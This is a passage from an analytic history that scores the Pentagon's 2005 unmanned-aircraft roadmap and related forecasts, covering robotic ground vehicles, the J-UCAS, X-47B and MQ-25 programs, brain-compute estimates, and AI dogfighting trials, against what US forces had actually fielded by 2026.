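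Almost none of these ground robots came from a long-range plan. Commanders sent urgent requests, and the Pentagon bought products that companies already sold. GAO noted that such purchases can take under 24 months, while normal programs take at least several years. By July 2012, only two ground robots had reached units as programs of record: the small scouting robot and the M160, a remotely controlled mine-clearing machine. The rest were paid for with wartime funds and had no permanent place in the budget, and the Army had to issue a special order that March to keep some of them.

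The urgent request process favored simple machines. The Army and the Pentagon also filed urgent requests for a ground vehicle to counter roadside bombs, which was the job planned for the robot with the navigation system. Officials ranked these requests too low to pursue, partly because the sensors for finding bombs were not ready.

Enthusiasm for the small robots encouraged hopes for armed ones. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Robots are fearless*, Brad Curran, an analyst at the market research firm Frost & Sullivan, said that troops loved ground robots and wanted more combat-capable ones as soon as possible. He said plans to add machine guns and grenade launchers were already under discussion. The demand for bomb-disposal robots was real, but it was poor evidence of demand for robotic fighting vehicles. A bomb robot can save a life while moving at walking pace close to its operator,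 whereas a fighting vehicle has to keep up with the vehicles around it.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army tried again in the late 2010s with the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an armed machine that would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and take the first shots in their place. It planned light, medium and heavy versions, but in 2023 it settled on a single light design and hired four companies to build prototypes. The first unit was due to receive the vehicle in fiscal year 2028. On that schedule, the Army's first robotic fighting vehicle would have arrived 13 years after Congress's deadline for making a third of the fleet unmanned.

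The Army canceled the program in May 2025 as part of a wider reorganization. Army leaders had concluded that the vehicle was too expensive, given that a cheap drone could destroy it. That August the Army hired three companies, Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI, to fit self-driving software to a light truck that infantry units already used, so that soldiers could try it in 2026. These prototype contracts were far smaller than the canceled program.

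A simpler robot did reach the infantry. The project office's 2012 list of planned programs included a carrier for a squad's equipment, and the Army later ordered 624 of them from General Dynamics. The eight-wheeled carrier does roughly the Donkey's job, but a soldier steers it with a hand controller, while the vehicle the National Academies described would have followed on its own.

### Why driving was harder than flying

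An aircraft at altitude has almost nothing to run into, so its autopilot can fly between GPS coordinates without recognizing anything on the ground, as the Predator's did. A vehicle driving off-road has to judge the surface ahead continuously, including whether tall grass hides a rock and whether a dark patch is a shadow or a hole.

Speed makes this much worse, and some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose a vehicle needs half a second to detect a hazard and react, and then brakes on loose ground at 4 meters per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

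distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

At 20 km/h this comes to about 7 meters, and at 60 km/h to about 43 meters. To a camera two meters above the ground, a ditch one meter wide takes up nearly 2 degrees of the view from 7 meters away but about 0.06 degrees from 43 meters, some 30 times less. At triple the speed, the vehicle therefore has to recognize the same ditch from a much smaller part of the image, with no more time to process it. This fits the record of the General Dynamics system, which coped at moderate speeds but whose high-speed software was unfinished.

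Aircraft are easier to automate than ground vehicles, but they lose much of that advantage when they fly low. The Army was still testing its self-flying Black Hawk in 2012, decades after aircraft had flown whole missions automatically at high altitude.

Remote control is also harder on the ground. A drone can usually keep a clear line to a radio mast or a satellite, while a hill or a wall can block a ground robot's signal. Troops in Afghanistan needed radio repeaters to control their robots inside culverts, caves and buildings, and the project office developed a repeater kit after an urgent request. In the Army's early trials of robotic combat vehicles, each robot also needed two soldiers, one to drive and one to operate the weapon. They rode in another vehicle nearby, so the robots made the crew somewhat safer but did not reduce the number of soldiers needed.

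## The Pentagon's 2005 timetable for unmanned aircraft missions

In August 2005, the Pentagon's civilian staff published a roadmap for unmanned aircraft. One chart gives a five-year window for unmanned aircraft to enter each of eleven missions, all of which crewed aircraft were flying at the time. Nine of those windows have ended.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that unmanned aircraft "may eventually supplement" crewed ones in these roles. A forecast therefore came true if American units regularly used unmanned aircraft for the mission, even if crewed aircraft still did most of the work. Most of the forecasts whose periods have ended failed even this lenient test.

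### Six endurance missions and five weapon missions

Six of the missions need an aircraft that can carry heavy equipment and stay in the air for more than 24 hours. Large surveillance aircraft carry specialists on board to operate their sensors. For several of the six missions, the staff proposed moving these specialists into vans on the ground and putting the sensors on an unmanned aircraft. The Air Force already had specialists working from the ground when its U-2 spy planes intercepted signals.

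The other five missions involve attacks. The staff expected unmanned aircraft to start with electronic warfare, then move to bombing and finally to air combat. They warned that progress would depend on greater autonomy, because these missions require many decisions in a short time.

Air & Space Forces Magazine listed the windows below in November 2005. They are shown with what American units had received by December 2026. "SEAD" stands for suppression of enemy air defenses.

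| Mission | In plain words | Window | What US forces fielded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication relay | Pass radio signals between units that cannot reach each other | 2005–10 | Global Hawks with relay equipment, over Afghanistan by 2011 | On time, or up to a year late |
| SEAD | Jam or destroy radars and anti-aircraft missiles | 2005–10 | Nothing; test aircraft flew mock attacks in 2005 | Demonstrated only, at least 16 years late |
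| Signals intelligence | Intercept radio and radar signals | 2010–15 | Global Hawks with signals sensors, by 2011 | On time |
| Maritime patrol | Watch ships across wide areas of ocean and hunt submarines | 2010–15 | Triton, first deployed in 2020 | Late, by 5 years |
| Penetrating strike | Bomb targets behind working air defenses | 2010–15 | Nothing | Not fielded, at least 11 years late |
| Aerial refueling | Give fuel to other aircraft in flight | 2015–20 | Nothing; a prototype refueled fighters in 2021 | Demonstrated only, at least 6 years late |
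| Integrated strike and SEAD | Do both jobs with one aircraft | 2015–20 | Nothing | Not fielded, at least 6 years late |
| Surveillance and battle management | Track aircraft and vehicles by radar and direct friendly forces | 2020–25 | Global Hawks that track ground vehicles, but do not direct forces | Not fielded, at least 1 year late |
| Counter air | Fight enemy aircraft | 2020–25 | Nothing; an unmanned jet shot down a target drone in a 2025 test | Demonstrated only, at least 1 year late |
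| Airlift | Carry troops and cargo | 2025–30 | Nothing yet | Window still open |
| Integrated strike, SEAD and counter air | Do all the combat jobs with one aircraft | 2025–30 | Nothing yet | Window still open |

Among the missions whose scheduled periods have ended, American forces fielded three of the five endurance missions and none of the four weapon missions.

Some of these scores are debatable. A Navy squadron took Triton, which the staff called BAMS (Broad Area Maritime Surveillance), to Guam in 2020, but the Navy did not declare it ready for regular operations until 2023. Using the 2023 date would make the slip eight years. But the Navy had sent a modified Global Hawk to the Persian Gulf region in 2009 for a trial that lasted more than a decade. A generous judge could count that as fielding and score the forecast as on time.

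The Predator and the Reaper do not fulfill the strike forecasts because they could not get through working air defenses, which is also why they did not count toward Congress's one-third goal. The roadmap called their attacks "armed reconnaissance" to distinguish them from penetrating strike. Militaries have also used one-way attack drones against air defenses, but these destroy themselves on impact, so they are closer to cruise missiles than to the F-117s and F-16s that the chart listed. The scores rest on public information, and the Air Force has flown stealthy reconnaissance drones in secret. An undisclosed strike version would change the result.

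The counter-air date surprised most observers, who had expected unmanned air combat much later than 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?*. The roadmap's own appendix also cast doubt on the date by putting counter air and airlift on a "to do" list until autonomy improved. In December 2025, weeks before the counter-air window closed, an Australian MQ-28 built by Boeing destroyed a target drone with a missile. The US Air Force is developing similar aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, and Lockheed Martin plans to fly its own candidate, Vectis, in 2027, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *Lockheed Martin Expands Vectis Production With Four Additional Aircraft*.

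The airlift forecast depended less on technology than the others did. The staff noted that NASA had already flown a Boeing 720 without a crew in the 1980s. They thought the main obstacles were persuading passengers to board an aircraft without pilots and persuading foreign governments to let it land. The staff could not use processor trends to predict when either group would agree, but they still gave airlift a five-year window.

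### The combat drone behind the weapon missions

The staff gave the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS) as their example for three of the five weapon missions. J-UCAS combined two research projects. The Navy and DARPA began one in 1999 for a drone that would slip into protected airspace and find targets for crewed aircraft, according to *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements*, a study for Congress (Gertler, 2015). The Air Force and DARPA had a separate project focused on attacking air defenses. On December 31, 2002, the Office of the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to merge the two projects.

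Boeing built the X-45A for the Air Force, and Northrop Grumman built the X-47A for the Navy. A Navy briefing, *The Future of Naval Unmanned Aviation*, lists their weights as 12,000 and 5,000 pounds. The planned successors, the X-45C and the X-47B, were to weigh 36,000 and 42,000 pounds, about as much as a loaded fighter.

The early tests went well. In 2004 an X-45A released an inert 250-pound guided bomb from its internal bay. In 2005 two X-45As flew a mock mission against simulated air defenses and determined together which was better placed to attack. A person on the ground approved the attack. The SEAD score in the table is based on this demonstration, which was modest because the radars and missiles existed only in software.

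The 2005–10 window for SEAD was never realistic, even if everything had gone to plan. The program's managers planned operational assessments for fiscal years 2007 to 2012 and expected a decision on whether to develop an operational aircraft in about 2012, two years after the window closed. The staff estimated 15 years from demonstration to operational unit, which would mean 2020 counting from the 2005 mock attack. The Navy did not plan to introduce its version before 2015.

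### How the joint program ended

DARPA handed the J-UCAS program to a joint Air Force and Navy office on 1 November 2005. The Pentagon had scheduled a contest between the program's two large demonstrators, according to *Who Killed the Killer Drone Redux* (2006), but it never took place. Three months after the transfer, the Pentagon ended the joint program in its 2006 defense review. It told the Air Force to begin work on a new bomber and the Navy to develop a long-range unmanned aircraft that could fly from carriers and refuel in the air. About $1.8 billion of planned J-UCAS spending for fiscal years 2007 to 2011 moved to the Navy's project.

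In a July 2006 briefing, *Unmanned Combat Air Systems*, Dyke Weatherington, who had presented the roadmap to reporters the year before, described the change to the program as a "restructure". GAO auditors wrote that the program had been "terminated". "Restructure" was a fair description for the Navy, because the work and money continued, but "terminated" was more accurate for the Air Force, which had wanted the drone for attacking air defenses.

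The program had been unstable before that. GAO recorded funding cuts and changes of leadership since 2003, and Axe (2006) reported in *Who Killed the Killer Drone* that officials inside the Pentagon did not agree on what the aircraft was for or whether to build it.

Some Air Force leaders doubted that an unmanned combat aircraft would be worth the money. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, a senior acquisition officer, told a seminar in September 2005 that if an aircraft was big enough to hold a pilot, the Air Force might as well put one in it. He said the secure radio links that replaced the pilot cost about as much as removing the cockpit saved. General John Jumper, the Air Force's chief of staff, was reluctant to let a drone take over air combat until someone had shown that it would match highly trained pilots.

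Hoffman denied that this was due to pilots protecting their jobs, and the roadmap's cost comparison supports him. It states that an unmanned aircraft reliable enough for regular flights in civilian airspace costs practically the same per pound as a crewed one. The roadmap still credits unmanned aircraft with two advantages, endurance and the freedom to risk an aircraft without risking a crew. Neither advantage required the Air Force to buy a drone instead of another piloted stealth aircraft, and the bomber it eventually developed, the B-21, has a crew.

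### What the X-47B did

The Navy narrowed its project to a demonstration of whether a stealthy unmanned aircraft could operate from an aircraft carrier, and its briefing slides described the system as "Not Intended For Operational Use". The think tank CSBA had a larger role in mind for the aircraft that would follow. CSBA's *The Unmanned Combat Air System Carrier Demonstration Program* (2007) argues for that role on the grounds that future carriers would need aircraft with more range, endurance and stealth.

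In 2006 a Navy officer expected carrier trials of an unmanned aircraft in 2011. Northrop Grumman's X-47B first flew in February 2011, but it did not take off from a carrier until May 2013 and first landed on one that July. Carrier landings are among the hardest routine tasks in aviation because the deck moves and the aircraft's tail hook has to catch one of a few cables. The X-47B continuously corrected its approach by comparing its own satellite position with the ship's, which it received over a data link. On a later attempt it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers and diverted to an airfield on shore, as its software required.

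In April 2015 the X-47B also became the first unmanned aircraft to refuel in flight. Without anyone steering, it flew up behind a tanker and put its fuel probe into the basket at the end of the tanker's trailing hose.

The roadmap separately forecast fully automated aerial refueling by 2010–15. It listed this as a way to extend the endurance of unmanned aircraft, so the forecast refers to a drone that receives fuel, while the refueling mission on the chart refers to a drone that supplies it. The technology worked in a test in 2015, the last year of the window, but no unit has received it. The forecast therefore scores as "demonstrated only" and is at least 11 years late. Airbus has since sold crewed tankers that can steer their own refueling boom into the receiving aircraft, but that automates the tanker operator's job and does not extend a drone's endurance.

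The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on the demonstration, according to Gertler, and then retired the aircraft.

### From strike drone to tanker

In 2011 the Pentagon let the Navy start planning an aircraft that squadrons would actually use, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS). Gertler traced how the work expected of the Navy's combat drone grew and then shrank:

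| Year | Program | What the aircraft had to do | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Navy research project | Find targets for crewed aircraft | Protected airspace |
| 2003 | J-UCAS | Attack air defenses, bomb, jam and gather intelligence | Deep inside enemy territory |
| 2006 | Navy successor to J-UCAS | Attack air defenses, bomb and gather intelligence | High-threat areas |
| 2011 | UCLASS, first version | Gather intelligence and bomb | Highly contested airspace |
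| 2013 | UCLASS, revised | Gather intelligence and attack the occasional terrorist target | Mostly undefended airspace |

The main cut came in December 2012, when the Joint Requirements Oversight Council made affordability the first priority. It set a $150 million cap on the price of the aircraft needed to keep one patrol going 600 nautical miles from the ship. Weatherington, by then the Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare, attributed the loss of strike capability to "fiscal realities". The Navy hoped to add the harder missions later, but meanwhile it was planning an aircraft that would do roughly what the Reaper already did, from a ship.

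By 2015 the contract was about three years behind schedule, and the Navy did not expect to have the system on a carrier before fiscal year 2022. In its February 2016 budget request, the Pentagon dropped the strike drone and asked for an unmanned tanker instead. The tanker became the MQ-25 Stingray, and Boeing won the contract for it in August 2018.

The change was made because a carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets refuel each other, which uses up flying hours on jets meant mainly for combat. The MQ-25 will take over that work, with surveillance as a second task. It also needs much less autonomy than a combat aircraft. It trails a hose from the same underwing pod that the Super Hornet carries, and mostly has to hold steady while the pilot of the receiving fighter does the delicate flying. In flight it manages its own engine, guidance and controls, while a person at a control station tells it where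 to go.

Even so, the tanker is late. A Boeing prototype refueled a Super Hornet in June 2021, but the Navy did not receive its first test aircraft built to the production design until May 2025. That aircraft first flew on 25 April 2026, about five years later than the Navy originally planned. The expected date of initial operational capability, when the first unit can use the system, has been postponed repeatedly. Trimble's *U.S. Navy Delays MQ-25 Program By Another 10 Months* describes a budget document that gave a date of mid-2026. By 2026 the estimate was 2029, four years later than the original plan, according to the policy site Legis1, and the Navy blamed production problems and a labor strike. The Pentagon's latest cost estimate was $19.4 billion, or about $256 million per aircraft.

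The Navy approved production of the MQ-25 in May 2026, when the new aircraft had flown once. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, had advised against relying on the evidence available. Its report *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* explains that the Navy's early assessment used data from the Boeing prototype, which had a different internal structure, fuel system and ground station. DOT&E had not observed the prototype's flights, and it found too little data to judge whether the MQ-25 would be effective. The approval is therefore weak evidence of how mature the aircraft is.

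Progress has been faster since then, though the aircraft has not yet flown from a carrier:

- June 2026: the carrier *Nimitz* took the prototype along on an exercise in the Atlantic, as D'Urso reported in *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked on USS Nimitz* (2026).
- July 2026: Boeing announced a second test flight, in which the aircraft raised its landing gear in the air for the first time, according to Satam (2026), in *U.S. Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight*.
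- September 2026: the Navy ordered the first three production aircraft in a $562 million contract, with deliveries from 2029. Seapower Magazine's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) gives the planned fleet as 76, including nine for development and testing. Boeing now has 14 under contract, as D'Urso noted in *Boeing Awarded LRIP Contract for MQ-25 Stingray* (2026).
- October 2026: the carrier *Ronald Reagan*, sailing in the Pacific, connected by satellite to an MQ-25A at Boeing's site in Illinois, more than 2,100 miles away, and controlled it. The Navy called this a first, according to Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026).
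- November 2026: the Navy and Boeing were preparing for the aircraft's first carrier tests, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*.

If the 2029 date holds, unmanned refueling will arrive nine years later than forecast and on a smaller scale than the staff had in mind. The roadmap listed the KC-135, KC-10 and KC-130 as the crewed aircraft for this mission. These are large tankers that serve whole air forces, and the MQ-25 will replace none of them.

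### Why surveillance arrived and strike did not

The surveillance programs succeeded, but not because they were better managed. The White House budget office's *Detailed Information on the DoD Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Assessment* gives yearly figures for large unmanned aircraft, the class that includes Global Hawk. The Pentagon wanted to keep cost growth under 10 percent but reported 57 percent in 2006. It planned to take delivery of 16 aircraft from 2003 to 2007 and received 12. The aircraft were supposed to stay airborne for 40 hours but managed about 30. The Air Force replaced the program manager for poor performance but kept buying the aircraft.

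The Pentagon kept buying unmanned surveillance aircraft because commanders were asking for surveillance. According to the budget office, regional commanders consistently ranked persistent surveillance among their most urgent needs. By February 2006 the Pentagon had more than 3,000 unmanned aircraft, about 2,000 of which were supporting operations in Iraq, according to GAO. Delays to Global Hawk left forces in war zones without imagery, but delays to J-UCAS left no comparable gap, because the Air Force and the Navy already had crewed aircraft for attacking air defenses, and no enemy in Iraq or Afghanistan had air defenses that required a new one.

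The relay and signals missions also required a much smaller technical step than the combat missions. Global Hawk already existed in 2005, and adding a relay or a signals sensor changed its cargo but not how it flew. The budget office cited the signals equipment as an example of a new need that the Pentagon had met quickly. The combat missions needed things that nobody had yet built. The roadmap listed five challenges for strike and SEAD: rules of engagement that might require a person to intervene, a way of attacking modern air defenses quickly, coordination with crewed aircraft, secure communications, and groups of aircraft that could adapt as they flew. It called automatic targeting "as yet unperfected".

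Some of the endurance missions show the same division between watching and fighting. Maritime patrol includes hunting submarines, with buoys that listen for them and torpedoes to sink them. The Navy gave that work to a new crewed aircraft, the P-8A Poseidon, and uses the unarmed Triton to watch the sea. The two are meant to complement each other, and Seapower Magazine's *Tech Demo Proves Out MQ-4C Triton and P-8 Poseidon Enhanced Interoperability* (2026) reports that their manufacturers demonstrated a closer link between them that year. Similarly, Global Hawks took over some of the radar tracking in the "surveillance and battle management" mission, but the officers who direct fighters from the air still fly in crewed aircraft.

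The Air Force fielded communications-relay Global Hawks but retired them in the early 2020s and kept a crewed business jet, the E-11A, for the same job. Demand for Triton is stronger. In July 2026 NATO announced plans to buy up to five, according to *NATO to add up to five Northrop Grumman Triton drones* (Yaylali, 2026).

### Does a canceled program refute the forecast?

Weatherington defended the roadmap as a forecast of technology, not budgets. If that is right, the 2006 review and the 2012 cuts are irrelevant to its accuracy. The X-47B is the best evidence for this view. It showed that a stealthy unmanned aircraft could land on a carrier and refuel automatically in flight, which many people had doubted. The refueling came within the forecast window, so the defense succeeds for automated refueling, where the technology was about on time but had no buyer.

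The X-47B tested little of what the weapon missions required. It never dropped a weapon, looked for a target or flew against air defenses or jamming. Of the roadmap's five challenges, it made some progress on working alongside crewed aircraft, when it shared a carrier's flight deck and landing pattern with a Super Hornet in 2014. The X-45A did face the other problems, but only in simplified tests with simulated enemies. Nobody knows whether a combat version would have been ready by 2015, so the cancellation doesn't settle whether the forecast was right about the technology. But the chart forecast the use of these aircraft, so its dates were wrong regardless of what the technology could do.

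The MQ-25 gives a rough idea of how long J-UCAS would have taken if it had not been cancelled. The Navy has supported the MQ-25 steadily since 2016, and its job is easier than combat. It will still have taken about 11 years to get from contract to first operational use, if the current schedule holds. If the Pentagon had kept J-UCAS, made its decision in 2012 as planned, and developed the aircraft just as quickly, the first unit would have received it in about 2023. That is 13 years after the window for SEAD closed, eight years after the one for penetrating strike, and three years after the one for a combined aircraft. The dates would therefore probably have been wrong even without the cancellation.

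## Official forecasts of when machines would match human thinking

The Pentagon staff who drew up the 2005 mission timetable warned that the combat missions would depend on greater autonomy. They expected much of that autonomy to come from faster computers, so in the same roadmap they forecast when a machine would match the human brain. In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence published an estimate of when artificial intelligence would arrive. The American hardware dates were, if anything, too cautious, but they were a poor guide to when software would take over any particular part of a pilot's job.

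### The 2005 argument

The Office of the Secretary of Defense reasoned in four steps:

1. The human brain is equivalent to a computer that runs at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) and has 100 million megabytes of memory.
2. The supercomputers of 2005 were within a factor of ten of that and could match it by about 2015.
3. By 2030 a processor of that speed should cost close to $10,000, which would make it competitive with a trained human.
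4. A combat drone could then acquire a fighter pilot's training and experience through "a post-flight download in seconds".

The staff described the first step as "generally agreed", but it was not. Their two figures match rough estimates that the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1998. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that detects edges and motion. He reckoned that it makes about 10 million detections a second and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain weighs roughly 75,000 times as much as the working tissue of the retina, so he multiplied by that ratio and rounded up to 100 million MIPS. In doing so he assumed that the rest of the brain is as easy to imitate, gram for gram, as the retina. For memory he counted 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at one byte each.

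The staff also contradicted themselves about 2015. In the section on processors, they predicted that supercomputers would match the brain that year, but four pages later they said microprocessors would. A supercomputer of that time linked thousands of microprocessors, so if computing power doubles every 18 months, the two events should be at least 15 years apart.

The forecast's most important caution is also in that later passage, where the staff wrote that how many lines of code amount to "thinking" was "still an open question" and that software was generally worse than people at recognizing patterns. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the sentence just before this caution but left the caution out. It said some drones would be "near-sentient robots" within two decades, and suggested that the Pentagon might be buying fewer crewed fighters because it expected cheaper unmanned ones.

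### When the hardware arrived

One hundred million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions a second. Engineers usually rate fast computers in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. If one of these counts as one instruction, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory passed the mark in March 2005, at about 135 trillion a second, five months before the staff published their forecast that it could happen by 2015. Their own assumptions also implied an earlier date, 2010, because a tenfold gap closes in five years if speed doubles every 18 months.

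The date of the $10,000 processor depends on what counts as an operation:

- With 16-bit numbers, a rough format that is precise enough for most AI, the date is December 2017, when Nvidia began selling a $3,000 graphics card that it rated at 110 trillion operations a second.
- With more precise 32-bit numbers, it is January 2025, when Nvidia launched a $2,000 card that passed 100 trillion.
- With ordinary instructions, which is what MIPS counts, it has not happened yet. A 2024 server processor with 192 cores, each running at about 3.5 billion cycles a second and finishing perhaps five instructions per cycle, manages about 3.4 trillion. That is a thirtieth of the target, and the processor costs more than $10,000.

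The 2017 date is probably the most useful. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it repeats the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and it would run most ordinary programs far more slowly. But neural networks, the basis of modern AI, consist mostly of that kind of arithmetic.

The memory figure, 100 million megabytes, is 100 terabytes. The staff's chart put a book, a CD and the Library of Congress on the same scale as computers, so the staff seem to have meant storage of any kind. Four of the largest hard disks on sale in 2025 could together hold that much. The 2025 graphics card had 32 gigabytes of working memory, about 1/3,000 as much.

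A related entry in the roadmap's table of capabilities forecasts "human-equivalent processor speed and memory in PC size for airborne use" for 2025–30. By 2025, a desktop computer could meet both numbers if storage counts as memory. No force has announced equipping its aircraft with such a computer, but the forecast could still come true by 2030. If it fails, hardware is unlikely to be the reason.

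Later estimates of the brain's speed differ by much more than these definitions do. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University, had considered the harder task of simulating the brain's cells, and their estimate depended on how much detail the simulation needs.

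| Operations a second | Estimate by | What the computer has to do | First supercomputer to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, and the 2005 roadmap | Match the brain's performance | 2005 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith | Match the brain's performance | 2008 |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulate simplified nerve cells | 2022 |
| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulate the cells' electrical activity in detail | None yet |

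If computers double in speed every 18 months, each factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by about five years. The top and bottom rows differ by eight factors of ten, so their dates are about 40 years apart. The single date of 2015 did not show any of this uncertainty.

Still, computing power turned out to matter a great deal for AI, and a different calculation from the same brain figure would have given a fairly good forecast. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 10²³ operations by the age of 30. OpenAI used roughly three times that number to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which could attempt a wide range of tasks after seeing a few examples. Someone who used the brain figure to estimate how much computing it takes to learn might have expected general-purpose AI at around that time. The staff didn't make this calculation.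 They were right in their fourth step that a computer can copy a skill in seconds, but some machine first has to learn it, and they didn't estimate how long that would take.

### Recognizing military vehicles

Automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data, had the earliest date of any thinking task in the roadmap. The staff expected it to work "for large numbers of military vehicles" in 2005–10. The table lists both an algorithm and a processor as requirements, but the staff had a trend line only for the processor.

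Their own appendix on sensors gave a reason to doubt the date, because it described target recognition software as not yet robust enough to replace human analysts. Target cueing, in which software flags something for a person to check, had already proved very useful, and the staff urged the services to invest in it. Yet on the same page they wrote that the technology for networks of small drones that find a target and only then alert a person was "available currently".

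The forecast period ended in 2010, and machines still lacked the capability. In March 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine center reported in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that software could recognize some simple objects, such as a tank with little clutter around it. The center expected recognition of difficult objects, such as a particular vehicle in a queue of traffic, to become achievable by the end of 2020. It expected most of the progress to come from civilian photography and augmented reality.

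The breakthrough came a year later, in 2012, when researchers at a university in Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs and cut the best error rate from about 26 percent to 15 percent. They had trained it on 1.2 million labeled pictures in less than a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. Together the cards ran at about 3 trillion operations a second, or 3 percent of the roadmap's figure for the brain. Better processors had helped, but the breakthrough did not require matching the brain's speed.

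In December 2017 the Pentagon's Project Maven sent AI software that searches drone video to units in the field. If that counts as meeting the 2005 forecast, the capability arrived seven years late. Counting it is generous, because analysts still checked what the software found, so it was closer to cueing than to recognition. The British estimate was more accurate. By 2020 commercial software could often find one face in a crowd, although it made mistakes.

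### The autonomy chart and the helicopter that lost its funding

The 2005 roadmap also has a chart called "Trend in UA Autonomy". Its vertical axis is the Pentagon's ten autonomous control levels, from remotely guided aircraft to fully autonomous swarms, and its horizontal axis runs from 1955 to 2025. The staff plotted existing aircraft such as Predator and Global Hawk and the goals of two development programs. The chart is too vague to score because it does not give a date for each level. A reader could easily conclude that swarms would reach the top level by about 2025, but the staff did not write that.

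The goals are easier to check. In one, the staff wrote that J-UCAS, the joint combat drone program that the Pentagon ended in 2006, would demonstrate at least level 6, at which a group of aircraft changes its plan during a mission. *UAV Avionics* (Adams 2005) described software that would let two different designs operate as one combat system, independently of people except for "pulling the trigger". In 2005, two X-45As did something like level 6 when they worked out together which of them should attack, though the defenses were simulated. On a lenient reading, this goal counts as "demonstrated only".

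The other goal belonged to the Unmanned Combat Armed Rotorcraft (UCAR), an armed robotic helicopter that DARPA and the Army were developing. According to the US Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005), UCAR was supposed to:

- fly at low altitude by itself
- cooperate with other UCARs and with crewed aircraft
- find and attack valuable targets
- do all this without a dedicated ground control station.

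*Darpa Losing Control of Killer Drones* (2005) quotes an Aerospace Daily reporter who wrote that the aircraft would have been the most autonomous unmanned aircraft ever built.

UCAR never got beyond its design phase. The next phase would have cost $160 million, which DARPA could not afford after the Army withdrew. DARPA's budget for the program fell from $35.4 million in fiscal year 2004 to $10 million in 2005 and nothing in 2006. FlightGlobal's *Withdrawal from programme leaves competing Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman teams without a sponsor* reported that the Army had spent several months reviewing its priorities for drones. The Army meanwhile went ahead with a more practical aircraft, the Extended-Range Multi-Purpose drone, which became the Gray Eagle. Soldiers control it from the kind of ground station that UCAR was meant to do without.

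DARPA published that budget in February 2005, and the staff published the chart with UCAR's goal on it in August. A second version of the chart, in an appendix to the same roadmap, leaves UCAR out, so the staff probably updated one copy and forgot the other. This small mistake shows that a program's presence on an official chart is weak evidence that it is still funded. The UCAR goal scores as "not fielded", and nobody demonstrated the whole system. In February 2022 DARPA and Sikorsky flew an uncrewed Black Hawk helicopter for about half an hour, but it was unarmed and flew alone.

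The research budget also matched the chart poorly. The staff counted about $2.55 billion of research relevant to unmanned aircraft across the department, of which 14 percent was for control technologies, including autonomy. The Air Force's laboratory planned to spend $19.3 million over six years on distributed control of several aircraft, the chart's label for level 8, and four times as much on more efficient airframes.

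The 2011 British note reused the chart but extended the time axis to 2035 and replaced both American goals with "Scavenger ?", after a drone that Britain planned to buy later in the decade. According to a footnote, the scale used a different definition of autonomy from the rest of the note. The drone that Britain eventually bought, the Protector, is a remotely piloted successor to the Reaper.

### AI against fighter pilots

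The roadmap's forecast of a downloadable fighter pilot is too vague to score because it has no date of its own. Machines have since learned one part of the job, dogfighting. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots from eight teams competed in simulated F-16s. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds.

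The rules favored the machine. Both sides could use only guns, at close range, and the software always knew exactly where its opponent was. It often won by firing head-on, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. Heron said its AI had learned from about four billion simulations. Once trained, the network would have been quick to copy, as the roadmap's staff had expected.

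DARPA next moved the software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified to fly like other aircraft. AI software first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not announce who won. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft while AI controlled it.

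Europeans reached a similar point in mid-2025, when the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI program fly a Gripen E fighter in mock long-range combat and tell the pilot when to fire.

These flights only demonstrated a machine doing part of a fighter pilot's thinking, since no squadron has the software for regular use. They also suggest that processing speed did not cause the delay. The X-62A team had to prove that the software would respect safety limits that a human pilot learns to keep. The UK Ministry of Defence expected this kind of obstacle in 2011, when it warned that testing and certifying software that makes its own attack decisions would be slow and extremely expensive.

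### Britain's estimate for artificial intelligence

"The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems", a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from March 2011, considered when AI would arrive because of the law of war. An attacker has to tell soldiers from civilians and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and the note judged that a machine would probably need AI to do this. It reported that estimates varied, but that there seemed to be a consensus on "more than 5 years and less than 15 years", or between 2016 and 2026, with a few outliers much later.

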